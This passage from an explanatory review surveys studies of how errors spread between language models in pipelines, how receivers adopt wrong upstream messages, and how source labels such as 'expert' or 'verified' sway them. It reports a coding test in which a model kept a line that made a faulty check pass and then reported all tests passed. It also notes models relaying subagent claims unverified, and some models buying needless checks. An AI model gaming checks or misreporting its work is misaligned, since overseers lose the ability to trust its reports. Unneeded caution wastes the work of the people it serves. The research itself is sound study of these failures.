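The survival rates may differ in pipelines with other kinds of errors or reference figures. The gates compared exact numbers from financial filings with the correct ones. A pipeline that summarizes patient records or drafts legal arguments will often have no such list. The inserted errors were also large. The wrong figure in the Boeing example is 12.8% too high, and every altered dollar amount was further off than that. Singh and Pawar didn't test errors below 5%, and their gates accepted any number within 2% of the reference. Models' own mistakes may also fit the surrounding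 text better than random changes do, which would make them harder to spot.

### When later calls reduce errors

Later calls don't always make things worse. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 two-model chains and 250 three-model chains on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each model received the original question and everything the earlier models had written, whereas later calls in the financial pipeline received only the previous call's message.

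The study tracks a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where a hallucination is a claim that is false or lacks support. A program splits each response into single claims and measures how closely each one resembles a set of reference facts. A language model also judges how likely each claim is to be fabricated, unsupported or contradictory. The final score combines both results and averages them over all claims, so a score of 0.27 doesn't mean that 27% of the claims are false.

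The score fell from 0.413 for the first response to 0.345 for the last in chains of two, and from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three. The researchers also matched claims between consecutive responses and classified what happened to each. They counted 35.2% as corrected and 19.4% as weakened, meaning closer to the facts but not fully right. Another 21.3% were hallucinations that remained, and 7.3% were hallucinations that got worse.

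However, factual accuracy, defined as agreement with the reference facts, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769 in chains of three. The two measures can fall together because a model can make a text safer by making it less informative. Suppose a response makes three correct claims that score 0.2 each and one false claim that scores 1, for an average of 0.4. The next model makes the false claim and one of the correct claims vague, so that both score 0.4 and neither states the reference fact. The average falls to 0.3, an apparent improvement, but the share of claims that agree with the reference facts falls from three quarters to half. In the experiment, models deleted 11.4% of claims and "overcorrected" another 3.8%, meaning that they distorted or removed something correct.

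It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the additional calls. In the main chains of three, GPT-5.3 always came first and Llama always last, so the first and last responses differed in both position and model. A separate comparison of all six possible orders helps to distinguish the two effects. GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 or 0.338 when it came last, compared with 0.422 when it came first in the main chains. This is a drop of about 0.09 with the same model, compared with 0.15 in the main result. GPT-5.3's accuracy was practically the same in both positions (0.789 to 0.791), so the loss of accuracy may have more to do with how Llama rewrites a text than with the length of the chain.

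The findings of Jamshidi and colleagues don't necessarily contradict those of Singh and Pawar. A model that reads a wrong statement about photosynthesis can correct it from what it learned in training and can return to the original question, but it usually has nothing to correct a wrong cost figure for one company in one year with. *Hallucination Cascade* lists experiments with inserted errors and with chains of five and seven models, but gives no separate results for them that would allow a closer comparison.

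Access to evidence seems to matter in other settings too. *Visual Multi-Agent System*, a study of models that work with images, found that errors about an image grow when later models rely too much on text to learn what the image shows. In Jamshidi and colleagues' comparison, a single model with retrieved documents was more accurate (0.815) than the chain of three but had a worse hallucination score (0.352).

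### Failures in traces of running systems

Controlled experiments can show what happens to an error that researchers insert. To learn how systems fail without inserted errors, researchers read traces, which are records of what each model in a system wrote and did. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks for combining models. They read 150 traces closely to develop a taxonomy of failures with three main groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between the models, and problems with verification.

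Missing or incomplete verification accounted for 8.2% of the failures and incorrect verification for 9.1%. Adding a reviewer doesn't help much if the reviewer approves bad work. Cemri and colleagues consider a final-stage check inadequate by itself. In ChatDev, a framework in which models play the staff of a software company, an additional high-level check improved task success by 15.6%. The systems studied used models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so the exact shares may no longer hold.

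The problem persisted in somewhat newer models. In December 2025, researchers at IBM and UC Berkeley applied the same taxonomy to 310 traces in which Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B handled faults in computer systems. Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure for all three. It may not have caused the failures, though, because a run that has already gone wrong gives a model more opportunities to approve something false. Gemini's traces averaged 2.6 types of failure and GPT-OSS-120B's averaged 5.3. In GPT-OSS-120B's traces, a single early mismatch in the reasoning could lead to a series of further errors.

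A case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is closer to the free-bus example. The later stages of a pipeline for estimating a probability produced a confident number without checking whether the evidence from the earlier stages had any substance. The paper classifies this as inadequate output checking. A single case doesn't show how often the failure happens.

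Traces of failures can't provide that rate either if researchers select them by outcome. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer taxonomy, covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. The same lapses may also occur in discussions that end in a correct answer, and without those for comparison, nobody can calculate how much a lapse raises the risk of a wrong one.

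### An agent misled by its own notes

A chain of calls can also consist of one model reading what it wrote earlier. Google's *Gemini 2.5* technical report (2025) describes an agent that the independent developer Joel Zhang built to play the video game *Pokémon Blue*. An agent is a program in which a model repeatedly chooses actions and sees their results. The game takes hundreds of hours, and the context cannot hold every step, so the program replaced the record of actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. Later calls therefore depended on summaries and a list of goals that earlier calls had written.

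When a model played Pokémon, false information about the game sometimes got into many parts of its context, such as the goals and the summary. Google calls this "context poisoning." The false information could take a very long time to correct, and meanwhile the model pursued impossible or irrelevant goals. At one point, it planned to walk into a house and out again to try to get a guard blocking an entrance to move. It also sometimes let all its Pokémon faint on purpose, which returned it to the nearest Pokémon Center and cost it half its money, when it could have simply walked out.

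False beliefs could also come from training. In the original game, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the player has to bring him tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed up the two versions several times and spent many hours looking for the tea or trying to give it to the guard. Each failed attempt was evidence against the plan, but the model continued.

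The system did have a reviewer, a second instance of Gemini that criticized the agent's play every 25 turns and tried to point out hallucinations. But it read the same context as the first instance, including any false notes, and Google reports that it was a source of some of the fixations. The review call in the financial pipeline had a similar limitation, since it could compare a report only with itself.

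For the second run, the prompt instructed the model to play as if it were completely new to the game and disregard its knowledge of items and events. This seems to have prevented several hallucinations based on other versions of the game. According to Google, it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge, which hurt its play in a few critical places.

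## How a receiving model treats a wrong message

The later calls in the financial pipeline couldn't see the company filings, so they had little chance of noticing a wrong cost figure. A receiver with the evidence in its own context should do better, because it can check the message against the evidence and reject the message if the two disagree. Gong and colleagues tested how well models do this at a single handoff.

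### The handoff experiment

In the experiment, an upstream model, usually GPT-4o mini, drafted an answer with some reasoning, and a receiver then gave the final answer. The researchers varied whether the receiver had the evidence it needed and whether it saw the upstream message or a neutral placeholder. In the main experiment, the errors in the wrong messages were the upstream model's own mistakes, not ones the researchers inserted.

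The 750 questions came from five benchmarks. BIRD requires writing database queries in SQL, and its evidence is a description of the database. HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA require combining facts from several passages, and DROP tests reading comprehension. The five receiving models were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus.

Gong and colleagues write τ for the value of a message, the change it makes to the receiver's accuracy. The evidence-message interaction, Γ, measures how much of this value disappears when the receiver has its own evidence:

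Γ = τ(without evidence) − τ(with evidence).

For example, GPT-4o mini answered 33.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly with neither the passages nor the message, and 67.4% with only the message, so the message changed accuracy by +34.3 points (τ). With the passages, it scored 72.9% without the message and 67.2% with it, so τ was −5.7 points. The difference between the two τ values (Γ) was 40.0 points.

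Γ was positive for all 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark. This is expected because a receiver that can find the answer in its evidence has less to gain from a message. But redundancy alone could lower a message's value to zero but not below it.

### How often wrong messages won

With the evidence available and no message, the five receivers gave 2,667 correct answers in total. Messages overrode 297 of them, or 11.1%. The rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-4o mini on 2WikiMultihopQA to 32% for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD. The table combines all five receivers' results.

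| Benchmark | Upstream answers that were wrong (%) | Correct answers overridden (%) | Average message value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 61.3 | 24.1 | −6.4 |
| HotpotQA | 50.0 | 9.7 | −5.3 |
| LBMusique | 43.8 | 13.7 | −0.7 |
| DROP | 18.3 | 4.8 | +10.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 13.3 | 6.7 | +3.5 |

Help and harm nearly canceled out, for an average change of −0.6 points, but the effect differed greatly between receivers. Messages raised the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, which solved the fewest questions alone, by about 8 and 6 points. They lowered the accuracy of the other three by 5 to 6 points. This fits Kawada and Kellis's finding that a more competent receiver needs a more reliable source. GPT-4o mini's drafts were reliable enough to help the two weaker receivers but not the other three.

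On the four benchmarks other than DROP, messages significantly lowered accuracy in 13 of 20 combinations. By Good's theorem, an ideal reader would expect to lose nothing from the messages. Better upstream models reduced the problem. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on HotpotQA and LBMusique rose by 1 to 29 points when GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 or Qwen-Plus wrote the messages it received, though some wrong messages still overrode correct answers.

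The 11.1% also understates the effect of a wrong message, because it includes questions on which the message was right. On BIRD, GPT-4o mini, working alone, solved 17 questions that the upstream draft got wrong. After reading the draft, it got 11 of them wrong, although the prompt warned that the draft might be wrong. In the 21 combinations where the researchers could check, 90% of overrides followed a wrong upstream answer.

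Receivers usually adopted the upstream model's specific wrong answer rather than becoming confused and giving a different one. Gong and colleagues checked 82 overrides on HotpotQA and LBMusique and found this in 77 of them (94%). Even if each question had only five plausible wrong answers, random errors would match the message only about 20% of the time.

### What the controls rule out

A long extra text might distract a receiver whether its conclusion is right or wrong. To test this, Gong and colleagues had another model rewrite the messages so that those with wrong conclusions supported right ones, and vice versa, while keeping their format and much of their evidence. The table shows the receiver's accuracy on HotpotQA, in percent.

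| Original upstream answer | No message | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| Correct | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |

In all 11 combinations of receiving model and benchmark that the researchers tested, accuracy rose when the message's conclusion was right and fell when it was wrong. Distraction alone can't explain the drop, because a similar text with a correct conclusion raised accuracy.

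The rewriting also changed much of the reasoning, so the researchers ran a stricter test. In correct messages, they changed only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated the conclusion. On LBMusique, this edit made GPT-4o mini abandon 12 of 48 correct answers and DeepSeek 13 of 51. On HotpotQA, they abandoned 9 of 81 and 10 of 80, respectively. Kimi K2.6 abandoned only 5 of 132 across both benchmarks. A stated conclusion can therefore change some receivers' answers even when the reasoning before it supports a different one.

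On BIRD, the same edit overturned only 1 of 113 correct answers, although ordinary wrong drafts did the most damage there. A wrong SQL query may need supporting reasoning to persuade a receiver. *Agents Catching Agents* (2026), a study of medical questions, also suggests that a conclusion has little influence without reasoning. When a single other model gave an arbitrary wrong answer with no reasoning, the tested model adopted it in none of 20 cases. In a separate comparison, models adopted wrong answers in 42 of 100 cases when the wording was confident and 14 when it was hedged.

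Reviewing an answer may change it regardless of the message, so Gong and colleagues asked receivers to review their answers both with the message and with a placeholder in its position. Among the HotpotQA questions with wrong upstream answers, three receivers together answered 47 correctly with the placeholder but wrongly with the message, and only 5 the other way around. The review step alone therefore can't account for the damage.

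The order of reading doesn't explain it either. When receivers answered from the evidence before reading the message, correct messages still helped, but answering first didn't protect them from wrong ones. So in the free-bus example, the writing call might still adopt the wrong figure even if it is asked to make its own estimate before reading the analysis.

The main result also held in two further checks. Some answers to yes/no questions had counted as wrong only because the message changed their format, but correcting the scoring didn't eliminate the overrides. Changing the label for the message's author made no detectable difference.

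### Citing the right evidence and giving the wrong answer

Asking receivers to reason step by step did not dependably help in Gong and colleagues' tests, as it should have if receivers were overlooking their evidence. On HotpotQA, GPT-5.4's override rate rose from 15% to 32%, while the rates of three other models barely changed. None of these changes was statistically significant. On LBMusique, Kimi K2.6 abandoned 14 of 15 correct answers without step-by-step reasoning and 10 of 18 with it. GPT-4o mini abandoned all nine of its correct answers either way.

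Reasoning worked much better against errors the researchers inserted. On HotpotQA, it reduced DeepSeek's override rate from 45% to 9% and Kimi's from 15% to 1%. A test that uses only inserted errors could therefore make this defense look better than it is. Natural mistakes may be harder to reject because they often come from plausible misreadings that the receiver is also prone to.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that reasoning helped models resist wrong answers without making them ignore right ones, but only on subjects where they could complete the derivation themselves. For example, a model can check a multiplication by redoing it, but it can't use reasoning to check how many people rode the bus last year.

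Gong and colleagues also examined the written reasoning, or trace, in 112 overrides. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 usually wrote almost none, even though the prompt asked for it. DeepSeek and Kimi wrote substantive reasoning in every case, and nearly always cited relevant evidence before giving the message's wrong answer. Two people classified the 60 DeepSeek and Kimi traces and agreed on 59.

In one example, DeepSeek was asked which of two directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the US. The evidence listed Wang's birthplace as Hong Kong and Richter's as Connecticut. DeepSeek chose Richter when it answered alone. After reading a message that chose Wang, it wrote that the other model "oddly picks" Wang, but then chose Wang too "for consistency."

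In other cases, the receiver used the evidence selectively. DeepSeek was asked when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa at football, and it had passages about a league win in March 2005 and a cup win in December 2010. Without a message, it gave the 2010 date. After a message that gave the 2005 date, it quoted only the passage about the 2005 win and called that the most recent.

A message can also change how a receiver interprets the question. When asked about the spouse of the leading lady in *Gone With the Wind*, DeepSeek without a message named Laurence Olivier, the husband of the actress Vivien Leigh. After receiving a message that named Rhett Butler, it interpreted the question as being about the character's husband. The question is ambiguous, so this override is less clearly an error than the one about the directors.

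The traces show that the receivers had found the evidence, but not why their answers changed. A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced it. *CRoS* (2026) describes a number puzzle on which seven models replaced the right answer with a wrong one from a hint, and most justified the new answer without mentioning the hint. The people who read the traces for Gong and colleagues also couldn't reliably distinguish receivers that saw a conflict and gave in from those that made up a justification.

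The experiment shows that the message's content changes the answer, but not why. A receiver might stop relying on its evidence once it sees a finished answer, or it might consider both and give the message too much weight. The second explanation would fit Kawada and Kellis's finding that models discount their own prior answers when another candidate appears. The effect might also be a form of anchoring, a pull toward a value the reader has already seen, or it might have the same cause as conformity to a group.

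### When a wrong answer comes with useful reasoning

A message that ends in a wrong answer can still help the receiving model. In one of Gong and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2.6 wrote the messages for LBMusique and got 87 questions wrong. On these questions, its messages raised the receiver's score by 10.5 points on average. The messages lowered the score by 22.8 points on the 18 questions the receiver could solve alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69.

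Kimi's reasoning contained the correct answer on 19 of the 22 questions where a wrong message helped. Kimi had found the right facts but drawn the wrong conclusion, so a receiver with no good answer of its own could use those facts to reach a better one. The same message is most dangerous to a receiver that already has the right answer and so has nothing to gain from it.

Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied this more directly in *Wrong but Useful*, where five model calls each drafted a solution from a different perspective and a sixth, the integrator, read all five drafts and gave the final answer. They defined a draft's value as the integrator's chance of success with all five drafts minus its chance without that draft. They repeated the calls because identical inputs sometimes produced different answers.

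One problem asked for the maximum possible reduction in a metal slab's thickness when it passes between rollers with a radius of 225 mm at an angle of 10°. The accepted answer was about 7 mm, and all five drafts were wrong. One of them answered 1.73 mm but included the formula

Δh = R tan²α,

which gives 225 × tan²(10°) ≈ 7.0 mm. Another draft answered 39.67 mm. With all five drafts, the integrator was right in 13 of 40 new trials. Without the draft that contained the formula, it was never right in 20 trials. Without the draft that answered 39.67 mm, it was right in 19 of 20. The researchers chose this problem because it illustrates both effects so clearly, so it doesn't show how common they are.

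To see whether such benefits were real, Yang and colleagues selected 73 wrong drafts by the model Gemma 4 31B that had seemed helpful and ran 20 new trials with each. The benefit passed their statistical test for 34 drafts, more than their upper limits of 11 to 21 for the expected number of false positives. In a separate test, drafts that had seemed helpful raised the integrator's accuracy by 20 points more than neutral text with the same number of words did, so the benefit came at least partly from the drafts' content.

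The finding may not generalize far. The result for Gemma became inconclusive when the researchers left out one of the five benchmarks, and the evidence for a second model, gpt-oss-120b, was weak. The prompt also required each draft to state its answer before its reasoning, which makes it easier for good reasoning to follow a bad answer. On problems that Gemma could solve alone, letting it reason first reduced the share of wrong drafts from 52.0% to 32.5%. A pipeline that lets models reason first will probably produce fewer drafts that combine a wrong answer with useful reasoning.

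Keeping only the useful errors is also hard. Yang and colleagues tried to predict which draft was best to remove, using a trained ranking model, a language model as judge, the drafts' stated confidence and their agreement with one another. None of these methods clearly beat removing a draft at random. The integrator copied numbers about equally often from helpful and harmful drafts, so the copying didn't show which drafts were helpful. Overall, Gemma was about as accurate with five drafts as when it solved the problems alone.

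### Other tasks and newer models

Gong and colleagues used questions with short answers that a program could check, and the receivers' evidence was always correct and sufficient. In a real pipeline, a search may miss the decisive document. The receiver then has more reason to rely on the message and less chance of detecting an error in it. The main experiment covered only one handoff. In a small trial with three models in a row, the last one attributed its answer to the upstream message in 7 of 16 cases.

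Most of the receivers were also small or old by late 2026 standards. More capable receivers had lower override rates on some tasks but not on others. On HotpotQA, the rate was 13.2% for GPT-4o mini and 5.7% for GLM-5, but on BIRD it was 20.7% for GPT-4o mini and 26.4% for GLM-5. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable receiver will keep its correct answers.

Other studies also found both help and harm, in different proportions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), models endorsed false answers on 14.2% of questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark when they saw no answers from other models. The rate was 9.0% after they read only correct answers from other models and 32.6% after they read only wrong ones.

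*Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports better results for questions about images. Real answers from other models helped all ten tested models correct errors, and five of the ten showed no measurable loss of correct answers. Unanimous answers invented by the researchers did more harm. The harm to a receiving model therefore depends partly on the mix of messages it gets.

Other participants' answers still influence frontier models. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to choose a word to fill a gap in a sentence. The prompt then included a report that another participant had chosen a different word. If the model sometimes chose that word on its own, a single report made it choose the word 22 percentage points more often on average. If the word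 would have given the sentence a very different meaning, even ten reports had almost no effect. The gaps had no single right answer, so the study measures influence, not error. But it suggests that plausible suggestions influence even new models more than far-fetched ones do.

In a larger test of recent models, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 programming requests. Each request began in a fresh conversation, with the code from earlier requests as its starting point. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. Accumulated errors alone could explain that drop. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, about 36% of chains would succeed, and agents sometimes repaired earlier mistakes, which would raise that figure.

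Other results from the same study are better evidence that errors persist because agents build on them unchecked. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code, and agents later repaired only 14 to 33% of the failures. When asked directly whether a piece of code was correct, models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. This differs from Kawada and Kellis's logic puzzles, where models relied on errors that they could recognize when asked, because models often can't recognize errors in code even when asked.

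A model can also notice an inherited error and keep it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a test in which a model took over another model's unfinished code. One line returned a wrong answer for one input so that a faulty check would pass. Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the answer was wrong but kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra removed the line and asked for someone to fix the check. One example can't show how often either model would respond as it did, but Opus 5.5's response resembles DeepSeek's response to the question about the directors.

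This problem may also occur in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a review by another model, Claude Mythos 5, which had access to the company's internal discussions. According to the review, preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the models it directs, without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it plans to include such settings in future assessments.

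## Whether models trust other models more or less than people

In Gong and colleagues' experiment, receivers gave up correct answers after reading wrong messages from another model. They might have resisted more, or less, if the messages had seemed to come from a person. Researchers test how much the apparent author matters by keeping a claim fixed and changing its source label, the words in the input that identify who made the claim.

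### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj gave 900 yes/no questions to four models: Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The questions were split equally among reading comprehension (BoolQ), multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA) and moral judgment (ETHICS). In each prompt, the researchers claimed that up to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. They invented these claims and chose at random whether the answer was right or wrong, so the source named in the prompt gave no information about whether the answer was correct.

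With nine wrong answers from experts, harmful conformity was 36.5% on BoolQ, 39.0% on StrategyQA and 63.9% on ETHICS. With nine wrong answers from other models, it was 16.0%, 15.5% and 38.7%. Wrong answers from friends had about the same effect as those from other models, within 2 percentage points on every task.

The raw figures understate the experts' advantage. If we subtract the errors the models also made without any outside answer, the expert label accounts for about 25 points on BoolQ and the model label for about 5.

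For Llama, the researchers could also read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". On BoolQ, nine wrong answers typically multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 10 when they came from friends, 40 from other models and 2,900 from experts. Other models therefore influenced Llama more than friends did, but the difference rarely showed in the final answers, presumably because Llama gave most of its answers too high a probability for either group to change them.

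In a second experiment, one person and one model gave opposite answers. The tested models changed their original answer in only 4 to 13% of cases. When the person was an expert, 81 to 95% of these changes were toward the expert's answer, depending on the task. When the person was a friend, only 28 to 40% were, and the rest were toward the other model's answer. Each source contradicted the original answer equally often, so a model with no preference would have split its changes evenly.

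These results don't support a general preference for people or for models. The expert label implies both that the source is human and that they know the subject, and Bajaj and Tiganj didn't include an "expert model" label to separate the two. The prompts also presented each answer as something the user had learned by asking around, whereas in a pipeline a program inserts the upstream message directly.

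*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. The study used 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, and added a sentence saying that someone had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence varied who had chosen it, but the wrong option for each question stayed the same. The table shows how often a model switched to the wrong option, as a percentage of the questions it had first answered correctly.

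| Model | Subject expert | Most people | Student | Another AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0 | 20.4 | 34.7 | 18.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0 | 9.1 | 14.5 | 11.1 |

The expert had the most influence on all four models. The order of the other sources varied, and many of the differences were small. Qwen followed the student almost as often as the expert, even though the prompt said the student had only guessed. The study doesn't report how often models switched to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence, so some of the lowest rates may be mostly noise.

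Following the expert could be reasonable, because the models answered only about 49% of the questions correctly by themselves. Their accuracy fell to 30% when an expert gave a wrong answer and rose to 85% when the expert gave a correct one, so an expert who was right half the time would have raised it to about 57%. A measure that counts only the correct answers that models abandoned leaves out this benefit.

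The same problem affects the results for sources with a stated accuracy. Raising a source's stated accuracy from 20% to 90% increased Gemma's rate of switching to the wrong option from 1.3% to 58.6% and Claude's from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT-5.4's rate hardly changed (7.4% and 9.6%), but that doesn't show that it was the most robust of the four models. It answered only 46% of the questions correctly alone, so if it treated the stated accuracy as true, it should usually have switched to the answer of a source that was right 90% of the time. Qwen followed sources 26 to 28% of the time whatever their stated accuracy, so it apparently didn't use the number.

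### Stated trust, bets and track records

The trust a model reports can differ from its choices. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) adapted two experiments on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust algorithms, even those that outperform humans. In 2024, Bo, Mok and Anderson asked eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane or recommending music.

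All eight models rated the human expert higher than the algorithm on average, by 5 to 31 points. The algorithm's rating rose when the prompt called it an "expert algorithm" and fell when the prompt called it an "LLM agent". So models at the time gave a language model even lower trust ratings than an unspecified algorithm.

In the second experiment, a model saw ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes. One of the two had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then had to bet $100 on one of them for the next prediction. The human was the better predictor in half the trials, so a perfect bettor would have chosen each equally often.

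Most of the models favored the algorithm over the person. When the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend, they bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time. In 35 of 48 combinations of model and task, they were significantly better at picking the stronger predictor when it was the algorithm. This difference disappeared when the prompt called both predictors algorithms, so it probably came from the labels. As an untested explanation, Bo and colleagues suggest that training text may contain people's distrust of algorithms, while developers train models to use software tools.

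Both patterns were weaker in newer models. In January 2026, the researchers repeated both experiments with six models from the GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 families. The models' average trust in humans and algorithms was nearly equal, and they rated the algorithm higher more often than the older models had. Their bets mostly followed the track records, with a smaller and only borderline significant preference for algorithms. The 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to how current models treat each other. An algorithm that predicts exam results is also quite different from a language model that drafts a report.

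In a long-running system, a source's record is better evidence than its label. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested how seven recent models use such records. In each of 324 scenarios, a model works with an imperfect partner and decides three times whether to delegate, check, help or take over. The prompt stated how the partner behaves and what each action costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 96.9% of the scenarios, compared with 62.3% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B.

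In many of the mistakes, the model was too cautious. In 32 scenarios, the model could test a partner's work, but the test cost more than it was worth. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of these and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. More than half of the unnecessary tests that models bought couldn't have improved any later decision. These models evidently don't trust every partner by default. But the prompts described the risks and offered the choice to check, which an ordinary handoff usually doesn't do.

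### Labels on messages that contain reasoning

In most of these experiments, the source gave only an answer, but an upstream model usually sends an explanation too. Gong and colleagues tested whether the source's label still matters when the message includes an explanation. They took wrong messages from an upstream model, with their reasoning, and presented the same text as a draft from a "teammate", as a draft from an "unverified tool", or without naming a source. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that receivers abandoned on HotpotQA.

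| Receiver | No message | "Teammate" | "Unverified tool" | No source named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.6 | 26.6 | 25.0 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 15.6 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 8.6 |

No difference between the labels was statistically significant. For GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, most comparisons were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Some of Kimi's comparisons were inconclusive because it abandoned too few answers. The same was true of all three receivers on LBMusique, where only 8 to 15 questions qualified. Gong and colleagues conclude that the receivers abandon answers because of the message's content, not out of deference to a teammate.

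This is compatible with the strong effect of the expert label. If a message says only that someone chose option B, the receiver can judge the choice only by who made it. If the message also quotes a document and argues from it, the receiver can judge the quotation and the argument directly, so the author's identity should matter less. Even so, the receivers followed the same bad argument under every label, including one that said nobody had verified the tool.

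Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *Label Over Logic?*. They showed news comments to 505 people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each comment had a label attributing it to a human, an AI or some combination of the two. On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, people rated fallacious comments 3.35 on average when they were labelled as human-written and 2.53 when they were labelled as AI-written. The models' ratings hardly changed with the label. However, the models were asked to judge each comment's logic and didn't have to decide whether to rely on it.

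Labels can still matter for longer texts. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) had models answer questions from documents and cite the ones they used. The models were more likely to cite documents labeled as human-written, even when a language model had written them. Chu and Huang cite a study by Sun and colleagues in which both people and models acting as judges trusted the same content more when it was labeled as human-written. But a model can cite or trust a text without adopting its errors. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, which tested a different label, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) found that models rated an answer slightly higher when the prompt called it their own, but corrected wrong answers just as often.

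Gong and colleagues' result also has a simpler explanation. None of their labels named a person, let alone an expert, so "teammate" and "unverified tool" may just carry similarly little authority, like "friends" and "other models" in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment. To decide between the explanations, a study would have to attach both strong and weak labels to the same answers, with and without reasoning. Without such a study, we can't rule out that a detailed message from an "expert" would override more correct answers than the same message from a "teammate".

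### Tool results and "verified" sources

In a pipeline, a claim can get a more authoritative label without anyone checking it. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) imagines an agent that guesses from a half-finished conversation that a customer is on the enterprise plan. The agent saves the guess to its memory. Four days later, a new session looks up the customer and receives the note as a tool result, with a record number and a timestamp. The note now looks like a database entry, although nobody has learned anything new about the customer.

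To test part of this scenario, Bronder asked Claude Opus 5 for the color code of an item. The model could name one of three codes or abstain. In some conversations, a tool result stated a wrong code. In others, the wrong code appeared in an earlier statement by the assistant, the model's own role in the conversation. In the first run, Claude gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 cases after a tool result and in none of 22 after an assistant statement. In a second run four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24.

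A third study, however, showed that Claude could adopt a wrong code without the tool format. This time the user's message announced two records in advance, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text, and told the model to inspect both. Claude adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 cases when the tool result named it, and in all 60 when the ordinary text did. The task description and the way a record is introduced can evidently matter more than its format. Claude had no evidence against the code it read, so adopting it was a reasonable way to complete the task. The experiment shows only what one model accepted as a basis for an answer in one artificial task.

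One version of the first study added ten fields to the tool result, including a support status of "unchecked" and notices that retrieval isn't verification. Claude still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 cases. When the code in the record was correct, Claude gave it in only 3 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 12 without the extra fields. So Claude abstained more often, but mainly when the record was right. The numbers are small, and this version changed too many things at once to show which mattered. In a separate run, Claude could check the code with a reliable tool. It did so in all 144 conversations and always gave the right answer.

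The word "verified" can have a large effect even in a single sentence. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then added a note attributing a specific wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of the models, the note overturned 45 to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which didn't give more wrong answers after the note.

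The researchers varied the note's wording for five open models, and it mattered a great deal. In each model, a hedged suggestion overturned the fewest answers and a note that claimed a verified source overturned the most. A factual note in the same format that endorsed no answer overturned at most 2.9%. The notes didn't say who had verified the claim or how. A reader who takes the word "verified" seriously has good reason to give the claim more weight, but anyone can write it, including an upstream model that has checked nothing.

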